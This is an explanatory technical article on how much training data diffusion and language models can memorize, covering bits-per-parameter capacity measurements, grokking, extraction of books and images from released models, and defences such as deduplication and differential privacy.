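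Wu and colleagues trained a network with 1,000 hidden units on 20 numbers. The staircase for 20 examples needs only 38 kinks, so the network had many more units than necessary. Even so, a higher learning rate kept it further from the empirical score. With ten points in the plane, a learning rate of 0.05 gave near-copies, while a rate of 2 gave samples that resembled draws from a Gaussian fitted to the points. The team trained for more passes at lower rates to make the runs comparable.

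Longer training does not remove this barrier, so it can easily be mistaken for a capacity limit. Lowering the learning rate does remove it. The theorem covers only small networks and plain gradient descent. In Marion and Wu's U-Nets, which were trained with Adam, higher learning rates delayed memorization relative to the amount of training but did not prevent it.

The form of the data can also delay copying. Many image generators run diffusion on a compressed version of each image, called its latent representation, which often has more dimensions than the images need. *How Excess Latent Dimensionality Delays Memorization in Diffusion Models*, an ICML 2026 paper, uses random features to analyze these extra dimensions. The extra dimensions add a group of eigenvalues between those for the true distribution and those for individual examples. The network learns in order of decreasing eigenvalue,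 so it has to work through the added group before it can memorize. Experiments on real and synthetic data support this prediction. Differences in how images are encoded can therefore make two models start to copy at different times, even if they have the same number of parameters and the same training images.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

The explanations predict different outcomes for a network trained to convergence. The reference point is the loss of the empirical score, which can be computed from the training set and is almost zero at low noise.

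| What prevents copying | Training loss at low noise | Share of copies | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little training | Keeps falling towards the empirical score's loss | Keeps rising | More steps |
| Learning rate too high | Levels off above it | Levels off | A lower learning rate |
| Too few parameters | Levels off above it | Levels off | A larger network |

An experimenter would first train the network until both curves are flat, then lower the learning rate and continue. If the loss still does not fall, but a wider network trained in the same way reaches a lower loss, the best explanation is that the first network has too few parameters. A poor optimizer could still be responsible, so it would help to repeat the test with several different optimizers.

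The loss curve and the copying curve are both needed. The partially memorizing denoiser of Buchanan and colleagues generates only copies, although its loss stays above that of the empirical score. The very wide networks of Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues can reach the empirical score's loss without generating copies.

The experiment would take a long time with large training sets. Bonnaire and colleagues' run on 1,024 faces had reached 47% copies after about 1,600 steps per photograph. With 32,768 faces, the same number of steps per photograph would take 52 million steps, or almost two months at the speed they report for two GPUs. Small networks are a better place to start. If the threshold is near one parameter per number in the data, a network with 1 million parameters would reach it at about 980 faces. By the formula above, that network should begin to copy after roughly 600,000 steps,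 which takes less than a day. Training it several times that long, on sets smaller and larger than 980 faces, could show whether the memorization time stops being proportional to n.

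## Language models: capacity measured in bits

Capacity is easier to measure in a language model than in an image generator, because a language model assigns a probability to every text. Researchers can convert that probability into bits and add up how much the model has stored about its training set, without deciding what counts as a copy.

### Information as a saving in code length

A language model predicts a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the product of these predictions is the probability p(x) of the whole text. A compression program that uses the predictions can write the text in about −log₂ p(x) bits. For example, a text with a probability of 1/8 takes 3 bits. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measure what a model has stored about a text by how much the model shortens this code:

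memorized bits = code length without knowledge of the training set − code length under the trained model

If the difference is negative, it counts as zero.

For ordinary text, the first term is hard to measure. A model may compress a sentence well because it has stored that sentence, which Morris and colleagues call unintended memorization, or because it has learned English, which they call generalization. To rule out generalization, they trained models on sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn independently at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Since 2,048 is 2¹¹, each token carries 11 bits and each sequence carries 64 × 11 = 704 bits. No rule can shorten the code for such sequences, so any saving on the training set must come from stored information. If a trained model gives a sequence a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the code takes 100 bits and the model has stored the other 604.

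Tan, Du and Feng (2026) checked this reasoning in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* using 1,024 random sequences that their models had never seen. The measured memorization averaged less than 0.25 bits per sequence.

### A plateau at 3.6 bits per parameter

Morris and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch for a million steps each, on random datasets of increasing size. When the dataset is small, a model stores practically all of it. Beyond a certain dataset size, the amount it stores stops growing. This maximum is proportional to the number of parameters, at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

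A model with one million parameters can therefore store about 3.6 million bits, or 5,100 random sequences. When trained on ten times as many sequences, it stores the same total, an average of 70 bits per sequence. Tan and colleagues observed the same plateau in a LoRA adapter with 197,000 trained parameters. It stored 620,000 bits when trained on 2,048 sequences, 620,000 on 4,096 and 653,000 on 8,192, so the average fell from 303 bits per sequence to 80. The averages would be the same whether the adapter stored part of every sequence or the whole of a few.

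Doubling the memory used for each parameter raised the plateau by only 9%. Models trained with 16-bit parameters stored 3.51 bits per parameter on average, and models trained with 32-bit parameters stored 3.83.

Morris and colleagues point out that these figures are lower bounds, because gradient descent does not search every setting of the parameters. The upper bound from bit counting is 16 bits per parameter at the lower precision. For a model with one million parameters, the threshold for random sequences therefore lies between about 5,000 and 23,000 sequences. This range is much narrower than the one from the image experiments, but it does not rule out a better training method that stores four times as much.

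Measured capacity also depends on how long the model is trained. Tan and colleagues trained all the weights of a model with 2.2 million parameters and found 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 steps, 3.62 after 64,000 and 3.95 after 256,000. By then, each doubling of the training time added only 2% to 4%. Stopping at 16,000 steps would have given an estimate almost a quarter too low.

Too much data can reduce measured memorization to zero. Tan and colleagues attached a small adapter to Qwen2.5-0.5B, a pretrained language model, and trained it for 16,000 steps. It stored 54% of the information in 3,200 random sequences but none of the information in 6,400. Because the model was pretrained on real text, it initially needs 1,068 bits for a random sequence instead of 704. The adapter must remove this excess before any memorization can be measured, and it did not do so with the larger dataset.

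### Test loss on real text

Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment with passages of web text, also 64 tokens long, after removing duplicates. For the first term of the formula, they used the code length under a stronger reference model, which stands in for general knowledge of the language. If the reference model encodes a passage in 200 bits and the trained model encodes it in 50, the trained model has 150 bits of unintended memorization about that passage.

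As the training set grew, the test loss rose until the information in the data roughly matched the model's capacity, and then fell. Unintended memorization also decreased beyond that point. This is double descent caused by adding data, which Nakkiran and colleagues also saw in translation models. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model that can no longer store passages one by one has to share information between them, which leads to generalization. They did not test this explanation separately.

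The agreement is better evidence for a capacity limit than a peak alone, because the capacity was measured in separate experiments on random tokens. It is still approximate, because the information content of a text depends on the reference model. A better one would assign the same passages fewer bits and move the peak to a lower ratio of data to capacity. The models also made many passes through small datasets, whereas large models in public use are trained on most of their text only a few times.

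### Telling whether a text was in the training set

A membership inference attack predicts whether a text was in a model's training set. The simplest version predicts "yes" if the model's loss on the text is unusually low. Morris and colleagues scored it by F1, which combines the share of "yes" predictions that are right with the share of training texts that the attack finds. Random guessing scores 0.5 here and a perfect attack scores 1.

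They fitted the scores of many small models with an S-shaped curve:

F1 = ½ × [1 + c₁ × S(c₂ × (r + c₃))]

Here S(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), r is the ratio of dataset size to model capacity, and the three constants come from the fit. (The paper inverts this ratio, but its constants give sensible limits only with dataset size in the numerator.) The score is close to 1 when the dataset is small and approaches 0.5 as the dataset grows.

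To check the law on larger models, Morris and colleagues chose datasets for which it predicted particular scores. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the results were:

| Training sequences | Tokens per parameter | Predicted F1 | Measured F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18.9 million | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| 76.8 million | 3.2 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 170.7 million | 7.0 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The prediction was least accurate in the middle, where the curve is steepest. There, a model with 124 million parameters scored 0.66 instead of the predicted 0.75. Still, the law held fairly well for models far larger than those it was fitted to.

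Current language models usually train on more than 100 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, the law predicts a score indistinguishable from guessing. This prediction is for an attack that uses only the loss, applied to an average text that occurs once in the training set, but not for texts that occur many times, which models can reproduce word for word.

### Facts at two bits per parameter

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many facts a model can store. They invented biographies of up to 20 million people, giving each a random birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and gender. These details come to 47.6 bits per person. The name adds a few more bits, because the model also has to learn which of 160 million possible names occur. For one million people, the total is about 55 million bits.

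Only the loss on the words that carry the facts counts towards the stored bits, so predicting a phrase such as "was born on" adds nothing to the total. Allen-Zhu and Li trained transformers with 1 million to 500 million parameters until each fact had appeared 1,000 times. At their limit, the models stored about 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. Models learned nearly all the facts when storing them all required at most 1.8 bits per parameter. The smallest model that can learn every fact about one million people therefore has between 24 million and 31 million parameters.

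The capacity a training set takes up depends much more on the number of facts than on the number of different texts. In one experiment, a language model rewrote each biography 40 times, and the models trained on these versions stored only slightly fewer bits per parameter. Counting a threshold for facts in examples would thus be misleading, because 40 passages about the same person take up little more capacity than one.

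When the models saw each fact only 100 times, they stored about 1 bit per parameter. Irrelevant data lowered this much further. Allen-Zhu and Li filled seven eighths of the training text with biographies of 100 million other people, each of whom appeared too rarely for the model to learn much about them. The amount stored about the remaining people fell by a factor of 20. Adding a special token at the start of each useful biography reduced the loss to a factor of two, which gave most of the benefit of removing the irrelevant text. Longer training also recovered most of the loss, so the irrelevant text had mainly slowed learning rather than used up capacity.

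Rounding the trained weights to 8 bits had almost no effect on the stored facts, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter. The 8-bit result agrees with the small gain that Morris and colleagues found from extra precision. Unlike the bit-extraction networks in the theorems, the models do not store facts in the last digits of their weights.

Allen-Zhu and Li calculate that a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) treats 2 to 4 bits per parameter as the plausible range and uses factual recall to estimate the size of models whose developers do not disclose it. It also cites a less optimistic estimate by Lu and colleagues, who calculated that storing every fact in the Wikidata database would take about a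 trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data.

### Why the measurements differ

*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* reports a much lower capacity. Its transformers had only about 5,600 to 20,700 parameters and were trained to learn a random label for each of up to 9,300 random inputs. A straight line fitted to their capacities has a slope of 0.785 bits per parameter, or 0.830 if forced through zero.

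The training method is a more likely cause than the short labels of about 7 bits each. The tiny transformers trained with heavy weight decay and with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, and both make random labels harder to fit. The scoring was also stricter, because a confident wrong answer subtracted bits from the total instead of counting as zero. No experiment has separated the effects of training and scoring from that of the models' small size. The short labels are probably not the reason, because in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) a two-layer transformer learned to map pairs of numbers to random 9-bit values and stored 2.9 bits per parameter.

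The table lists the main measurements. All of them are lower bounds on what the architecture could store.

| Source | Stored data | Training | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | Random tokens | All weights of a pretrained model | 3.95 |
| Morris and colleagues | Random tokens | From scratch | 3.51 to 3.83 |
| *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* | Random values for pairs of numbers | From scratch | 2.9 |
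| Tan and colleagues | Random tokens | LoRA adapters | 2.0 to 3.4 per trained parameter |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Facts about people | 1,000 exposures | about 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Facts about people | 100 exposures | about 1 |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Random labels | Dropout and heavy weight decay | 0.78 to 0.83 |

The gap between 3.6 and 2 bits arises partly because a model trained on biographies uses some of its capacity to learn sentence patterns and recognize the same fact in different wordings, which the researchers don't count. A model trained on random tokens only has the sequences to learn.

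Capacity depends on where the trained parameters are, even when their number and the data stay the same. Tan and colleagues compared adapters with about 37,000 parameters each. The one on the feed-forward layers stored 3.06 bits per parameter, and the one on the attention layers stored 2.03. Allen-Zhu and Li, by contrast, found that removing all the feed-forward layers from a transformer did not lower its capacity per parameter when it was trained on each fact 1,000 times, but lowered it by a factor of more than 1.5 when it was trained on each fact 100 times. The attention adapter may therefore have stored less partly because it needed more training. It was still improving faster than the feed-forward adapter when training ended.

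A model can also seem to lack capacity because its outputs are scaled too small. When Tan and colleagues attached an adapter to a transformer with random, frozen weights, the adapter stored only 0.71 bits per parameter. The frozen output layer kept the model from giving any token a probability above about 2%, so the model could save at most about half of each token's 11 bits. After they added one trainable number that multiplies the outputs, the same adapter stored 3.23 bits per parameter.

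Ordinary training may use very little of the available capacity. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned an adapter with 2.2 million parameters for three passes over 2,000 addition problems. At 2 bits per parameter, the adapter could hold about 4.4 million bits, but it stored only about 193 bits specific to those problems. It did store arbitrary information that was repeated. When they planted random eight-digit numbers in another training set, the adapter stored 4.5 of the 26.4 bits in a number that appeared once, and 23.8 bits if the number appeared 16 times.

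These figures also allow a rough check on the image experiments. The labelled diffusion model of Gu and colleagues had about 56 million parameters and appears to have stored near-copies of more than 32,000 photographs. At 3.6 bits per parameter, that is about 6,200 bits per photograph, a quarter of the raw pixel data, which is plausible for a near-copy. Their default network, with about 35 million parameters, would have room for about 20,000 photographs, but it stopped producing mostly copies when trained on little more than 1,000. If image networks store as much per parameter as transformers do, as this estimate assumes, the default network was still far below its capacity at that point.

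### Mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts model, each feed-forward layer consists of several alternative networks, called experts, and a router chooses one or a few of them for each token. Most of the parameters are therefore inactive for any given token, so it is unclear which ones count towards p.

Allen-Zhu and Li trained models with 32 experts per layer, in which each token used only 8.8% of the parameters. After 1,000 exposures, the models stored about 1.5 bits per parameter, counting all parameters, which is 1.3 times less than an ordinary transformer. After 100 exposures, they stored 1.5 times less. Capacity depends on the total number of parameters rather than the number active for each token, since counting only the active ones would give about 17 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures, more than the 16 bits of memory each parameter takes up.

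A theorem in *Mixture of Parrots* (2024) leads to the same conclusion. To memorize n random examples, a model with K experts needs on the order of n + K bits in total, but only about n/K + K of them are active for any one input, ignoring logarithmic factors. This is because the router sends each example to one expert, which stores only its share of the examples. With a million examples and 1,000 experts, the model needs about a million bits in total, of which about 2,000 are active for each input.

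Later experiments are consistent with this. *MoRE* (2026) describes a design that gives a model more parameters without increasing the computation per token. Models with this design memorized more phone book entries than standard mixture-of-experts models at every size tested, and the advantage grew with model width. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) examined small language models whose weights had been rounded to very few bits, and found that many could still write rare words but no longer define them. Its two mixture-of-experts models degraded unusually little. The paper attributes this to their large number of stored parameters, but two models are too few to establish the cause.

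### Grokking and the critical dataset size

Grokking is generalization that occurs long after a network has fitted its training set. The standard example is modular arithmetic, in which the answer is the remainder after division by a prime number (5 + 9 is 3 modulo 11). A small transformer trained on half of all such problems may soon get every training problem right but learn to solve the rest only much later.

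Morris and colleagues stated in the abstract of their 2025 paper that grokking begins when a model's capacity is full. The 2026 ICML version, now titled *How much can language models memorize?*, drops the word "grokking". The effect in the text experiments is different from grokking. Those experiments compared models trained on different amounts of data, whereas grokking happens within one training run, in a network that already has enough capacity to memorize its whole training set.

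Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain grokking as a competition between two mechanisms inside the network, one that memorizes the answers and one that computes them. Weight decay favors whichever gives the right answers with smaller weights. Memorizing takes larger weights as the number of examples grows, while the computation stays the same. In the simplest case, memorizing costs an amount c per example and the computation costs a fixed amount G. The costs are equal at

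D_crit = G/c

Above this critical dataset size, the network eventually computes the answers, even if it memorized them at first. With less data, memorizing still incurs the smaller weight decay penalty. The strength of the weight decay multiplies both penalties, so it doesn't affect which is smaller. This fits Jermyn's finding that weight decay did not change the point at which the network switched from storing examples to storing features.

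To test the account, Varma and colleagues trained networks on full datasets until they solved every problem, then continued training on a small part of the data for another 100,000 steps. When that part was small enough, the networks lost their ability to solve the other problems, an effect the researchers call ungrokking. These networks already had the general solution, so training must have favored memorization for some reason other than its being easier to find.

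The critical size, D_crit, is not sharp. Networks that went through ungrokking on about 800 to 1,000 examples ended with about 70% test accuracy, while networks trained from scratch needed about 2,000 examples to reach the same accuracy. Varma and colleagues call D_crit an oversimplified concept because a network's starting point and course of training affect which mechanism it ends up with.

D_crit must be smaller than n*(p) wherever grokking occurs, because the network first memorizes a training set and then abandons that solution for a cheaper one. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* adds a third dataset size, at which generalizing becomes faster than memorizing:

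| Dataset size | Above it | If the labels follow no rule |
|---|---|---|
| Where the learning times cross | Generalizing is faster than memorizing | Does not exist |
| D_crit | Generalizing takes smaller weights | Does not exist |
| n*(p) | Memorizing the whole set is impossible | Still exists |

In the paper's experiments on modular division with the prime 107, the training set has 5,671 problems, and random labels for them would take about 38,000 bits. At 0.785 bits per parameter, a model with about 49,000 parameters should be able to store them. Yet a model with 137,000 parameters, 2.8 times as many, still generalized without delay in at least one of ten runs. All ten runs memorized first only when the model had about 145,000 parameters or more.

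A model with spare capacity can skip memorization because memorizing becomes very slow long before the model is full. Under the paper's fitted exponential formula, fitting random labels takes about 37 passes when the data would fill a tenth of the model's capacity and about 3,100 when they would fill half. As models grew, generalization time fell less steeply than memorization time, so small models generalized first and large ones memorized first. The model size at which the two times were equal predicted where consistent grokking began, though the actual size was typically about a third smaller.

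The paper extrapolated both times to larger primes and predicted that no model of any size would grok in every run above a prime of about 168. The experiments roughly confirmed this. Five of the tested models with primes between 173 and 191 still grokked in every run, but none did at 193, 197 or 199. For those datasets, even models with ample capacity often generalize immediately, so their behavior does not show where n*(p) lies.

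The switch for real text comes much closer to capacity, probably because text leaves more to memorize. Once a network can do modular division, storing individual problems no longer lowers its loss, because it can already answer all of them. A model that has learned English perfectly still cannot predict the exact words of a particular passage, so storing the passage always lowers the training loss further. The same is true of diffusion models, where even the true score has a higher training loss than the empirical score.

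## What released models reproduce although their data exceed capacity

Developers train released models on far more data than the models can store, but researchers have recovered photographs and an almost complete book from them. This is possible because training divides a model's capacity very unevenly among its training examples. An equal division would leave too little capacity to store a copy of any example.

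### Capacity per image and per token

Cooper (2024), in *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness*, estimates the threshold for two versions of Stable Diffusion. The estimate comes from CommonCanvas, a project that trained image generators only on photographs with Creative Commons licenses and needed to know whether there were enough of them. It assumes that each parameter can store one number from the training data:

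critical size = number of parameters / numbers per image

These generators work on latent representations. An encoder reduces a color image of 256 by 256 pixels from 196,608 numbers to 4 × 32 × 32 = 4,096. The denoising network of Stable Diffusion 2 has 866 million parameters, so its critical size is about 0.2 million images. The network of Stable Diffusion XL has 2.6 billion parameters and a critical size of about 0.6 million. The smaller of the project's two collections has about 25 million images, more than 100 times the critical size for Stable Diffusion 2. At 512 by 512 pixels, each latent representation has four times as many numbers, and the critical size for Stable Diffusion 2 falls to about 53,000 images.

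A network may store more or less than the assumed one number per parameter. The U-Nets that Gu and colleagues trained without labels stopped producing mostly copies at training sets 11 to 14 times smaller than this assumption predicts. A network seemed to store more than the assumption allows when each photograph had its own label, and a distinctive caption may have the same effect. Even if the critical size were ten times larger, 25 million images would be far above it.

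Language models are further past the threshold. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens. At the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured in much smaller models, Llama can hold about 29 billion bits, or 0.002 bits per training token. If ordinary prose takes about 3 bits per token for a model that has never seen it, this capacity is about 1,500 times too small for the training set. Even if the model could use all 16 bits of every parameter, its capacity would be about 350 times too small.

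The table applies the figure of 3.6 bits to several models, assuming that it also holds for image networks.

| Model | Parameters | Training data | Capacity per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2 network, smaller CommonCanvas collection | 866 million | 25 million images | 125 bits per image |
| Comma | 7 billion | 2 trillion tokens | 0.013 bits per token |
| OLMo 3 32B | 32 billion | about 6 trillion tokens | 0.019 bits per token |
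| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | about 15 trillion tokens | 0.017 bits per token |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | about 15 trillion tokens | 0.002 bits per token |

### Photographs and books in the outputs

In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered about a hundred training images from an early version of Stable Diffusion. They searched among the images that occurred most often in its training data, so the count is a poor estimate of how many images the model stored in total. According to *Quantifying the Ease of Reproducing Training Data in Unconditional Diffusion Models* (2025), they also identified 1,280 memorized photographs from CIFAR-10, a far smaller training set.

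Books give a more detailed picture because researchers can check them passage by passage. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books that was part of the training data for several of the models. They counted a 50-token passage as memorized if the model, given the text just before it, had at least a 0.1% chance of producing it word for word.

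By this standard, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 0.6% of randomly chosen Books3 passages. For most of the 200 books, the memorized passages covered less than 2% of the text. But they covered about 96% of the first Harry Potter novel and effectively all of George Orwell's *1984*. The model also generated the entire Harry Potter book almost exactly, with a similarity of 0.992 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

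The ratio of data to capacity does not predict which model stores a given book. The passages that Llama 3.1 70B had at least a 1% chance of reproducing covered 91% of the Harry Potter novel, compared with 25% for Llama 1 65B. Meta trained the newer model on about ten times as much text with nearly the same number of parameters, so it would have memorized less of the book if capacity were divided evenly across the training text. Models of similar size from different companies also differed. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 49% of *The Alchemist*, compared with 4% for a DeepSeek model and 6% for a Qwen model. Nobody outside the companies knows how often each book occurred in their training data.

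Commercial chat systems add safeguards against such copying, but Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found in *Extracting books from production language models* that four of these systems could still reproduce parts of copyrighted books. The systems mostly reproduced 10% of a book or less, but in a few cases they reproduced nearly the whole text.

Models reproduce a small but not negligible share of ordinary training text. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) tested OLMo 2 32B, an open model, on 10,000 passages from the Wikipedia articles in its training data. Again counting any passage the model had at least a 0.1% chance of generating, it reproduced 1.42% of them word for word and 2.57% if up to five tokens could differ. The rate was close to zero for articles written after training. *Probabilistic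 "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026), a law paper, cites earlier estimates that language models memorize between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences.

Larger models reproduce more of their training text. Cooper and colleagues counted 240 extractable passages of *The Great Gatsby* in Llama 2 7B and 4,324 in Llama 2 70B, which is 18 times as many passages for ten times as many parameters. Greater capacity could explain this, but so could faster memorization in larger networks.

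### Stored text that rarely appears

A model can also continue a passage correctly because the passage is easy to predict. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, correct for this by comparing training text with similar text the model has never seen. OLMo 2 32B completed 7.54% of Wikipedia passages correctly when the completion was ten tokens long. The comparable rate for articles written after training was 1.84%, so prediction could account for about a quarter of the apparent copying. For 50-token completions, the rates were 0.74% and at most 0.04%.

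They compared each training book with a newer one by the same author. A passage counted as memorized if the model gave it a higher probability than any passage in the newer book, excluding quotations from older works. By this measure, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, just over half of *The Hunger Games* and nearly a third of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, but almost nothing of *Killer Instinct*.

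Much of this text would never appear in practice. Only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* consists of passages that the model would almost certainly produce word for word within 100,000 tries. The least likely memorized passages have probabilities of 10⁻²¹ or less. At a thousand tries per second, producing one of them would take almost seven times the age of the universe.

A model can store part of a passage without being able to reproduce it. If the model would produce a 50-token passage with probability 10⁻²¹, encoding the passage with that model takes about 70 bits. Unfamiliar prose of the same length would take 150 bits, at 3 bits per token. The model may therefore hold about half the information in the passage and still have no realistic chance of producing it. A passage with a 0.1% chance of appearing takes only 10 bits, so the model holds nearly all of it. Capacity limits both partial and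 nearly complete storage, but counts of copied passages capture only nearly complete storage.

### How a small share of the data takes up the capacity

Repetition is the best-documented reason that models store some texts more fully than others. A novel of 130,000 tokens takes about 390,000 bits to store at 3 bits per token. If the novel occurs once in the training set, storing it shortens the encoded training set by 390,000 bits. If it occurs 100 times, storing it saves 39 million bits but uses no more capacity. A model with limited capacity therefore lowers its loss most by storing repeated text and general patterns that help predict many texts.

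Repetition also speeds up memorization. In the kernel calculation of Favero and colleagues, the time to store an example is proportional to n because only 1/n of the noisy training data lies around it. By the same reasoning, an image that occurs k times has k/n of the data around it, so the network should store it about k times sooner. An image that occurs 1,000 times among two billion would take as long to store as an image that occurs once among two million. Training can therefore end after the network has stored the most repeated images but long before it would store a typical one.

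*LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compares the outputs of three models with their complete training data. Given the first 50 tokens of a training document, Comma continued with the document's next 50 tokens in about 2% of cases, mostly for documents that occurred more than once. Of these outputs, 13.6% contained a passage of at least 50 tokens from somewhere in the training data, but only 5.1% contained one that occurs there just once. When OLMo 3 32B reproduced a passage this long, the passage's opening typically occurred 18 to 71 times in the training data. *Memorization* (Ma, Domingo and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama 3 70B models reproduce larger portions of popular books, which probably occur more often in the training data.

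Much of the stored text is of little interest. With no prompt, 41% of OLMo 3 32B's outputs contained at least 50 consecutive tokens from its training data, mostly coding exercises and other program code. Comma often produced licenses and code. With everyday sentences as prompts, fewer than 1% of the outputs from any tested model contained a match that long.

Factors other than repetition also affect which texts a model memorizes. In the artificial language of Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues, the first strings that networks copied were made of common parts, even though no string occurred twice. Each part had occurred in many other strings, so the network had less left to learn. Several studies of language models have instead found that rare or unusual texts are overrepresented among memorized ones. After a model has learned the general patterns, its loss on such texts remains higher, so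 it has more to gain from memorizing them. The two findings concern different data and different measures of rarity, and nobody has established when each effect dominates.

*A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) also finds that memorization is uneven, with scores clustering at the two extremes in all the models it compares. Rates vary greatly between model families, from nearly 10% for StarCoder, a code model, down to OLMo 1, which has the lowest.

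### Why accuracy can require memorization

In *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020), Vitaly Feldman argued that a classifier may need to memorize rare examples to reach the best possible accuracy. Many kinds of data have a long tail, meaning many very rare subgroups. For example, a collection of bird photographs may contain only one picture of each of many species.

Suppose that 10,000 of 100,000 training photographs are the only examples of their subgroup, and that each of these subgroups makes up one in 200,000 future photographs on average. Together they account for 10,000/200,000, or 5%, of future photographs. A classifier that learns nothing from the single examples will get most of that 5% wrong. In a simplified model, Feldman proved that failing to fit single examples raises the expected error by at least

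(number of single examples the classifier gets wrong) × (expected frequency of their subgroups)

During training, the classifier can't distinguish useless single examples, such as a mislabeled photograph or a freak case, from useful ones, such as the first example of a rare species. Fitting all of them does little harm, because the useless ones seldom resemble later inputs. The best strategy is then to memorize the labels of many examples, including some that turn out not to help.

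The argument implies that a network too small to fit rare cases loses accuracy, but it does not show that a generator has to copy its training data. A language model may need to remember a fact that appears in only one document, but it can do so without storing the document's wording. Feldman's theorem concerns labels, which take far fewer bits to store than a page of text or a photograph.

### What the threshold is worth as protection

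The threshold limits how much a model can store in total. At 390,000 bits per novel, the 29 billion bits of Llama 3.1 8B could hold about 70,000 novels, or about 0.06% of its training data, if the model stored nothing else. This makes it unlikely that the model has memorized a text picked at random, but it does not protect any text that is among the 70,000, and an author cannot tell from the limit which texts those are.

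Models often fail to memorize books for reasons other than limited capacity. By the same calculation, Llama 3.1 70B could hold about 650,000 novels. If every book in Books3 were a novel of this length, the whole collection would take up about a third of the model's capacity. Yet the model had memorized only about 0.6% of random Books3 passages by the 0.1% standard. General knowledge and other data also use capacity, but the more likely reason is that most books appeared too few times in the training data for the model to learn their wording.

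The threshold is even less useful for protecting privacy, because personal details are short. A ten-digit phone number takes about 33 bits, so 29 billion bits would hold more than 800 million of them. The membership law of Morris and colleagues offers some reassurance about average texts in a training set this large, but not about personal details that appear on hundreds of pages.

Copyright law also applies to individual works rather than averages. Cooper and colleagues argue in their study of books that a model that has memorized a substantial part of a book may count as a copy or derivative work of it, though fair use might still excuse this. They doubt that authors can sue as one class over memorization, since a model may store one author's book almost completely and another's hardly at all. Ahmed and colleagues report that a German court found that memorized text inside a model can infringe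 copyright, though the ruling was under appeal when they wrote. If other courts agree, stored passages could infringe even when nobody can realistically extract them.

Fine-tuning can remove the protection against memorization that a large training set gives. A fine-tuning set of a few hundred photographs is far below Stable Diffusion's critical size, however large the original training set was. The version that Gu and colleagues fine-tuned on 400 photographs produced many copies.

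### Deduplication and differential privacy

Deduplication removes repeated examples from the training set, so no text or image gets many times the usual weight. It directly addresses the main known cause of uneven storage without requiring a smaller model. The results for Comma suggest it could prevent much of the copying.

Removing duplicate documents cannot prevent all reproduction of training text. Barmina and colleagues found that 6.6% of Comma's unprompted outputs contained at least 50 consecutive tokens from a passage that occurs only once in the training data. Removing duplicates also leaves famous quotations that appear in many different documents. Phi 4 was not trained on whole copyrighted books, but it could still reproduce such quotations from one of the books that Cooper and colleagues tested. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues conclude from their experiments with unique strings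 that removing duplicate examples provides no meaningful guarantee of privacy.

Differential privacy does provide a guarantee for each example. It compares two training runs that differ only in whether they include that example. For every possible outcome,

probability with the example ≤ e^ε × (probability without it) + δ

Here ε sets the strength of the guarantee and δ is a very small allowance for failure. With ε = 1 and δ close to zero, an outcome that has a one in a million chance without the example has at most a 2.7 in a million chance with it. The usual training method limits how much each example can change the parameters in one step, then adds random noise to hide the remaining influence.

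Unlike the threshold, this guarantee holds however much spare capacity the network has. It also covers everything that anyone could compute from the finished model, including information that never appears in its outputs. But the guarantee weakens quickly with repetition. If a text appears as ten separate examples, the factor e rises to e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Developers therefore also need to deduplicate the data and decide what counts as one example. If they split a novel of 130,000 tokens into sequences of 1,000 tokens, a guarantee for each sequence does not give the whole book the same guarantee.

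The noise also makes it harder to learn from examples that occur only once. If Feldman's argument applies, strong differential privacy lowers accuracy on rare cases because it keeps the model from depending much on any single example. A developer can reduce this loss of accuracy by collecting more examples of each rare case, so that the same information comes from many people or works.
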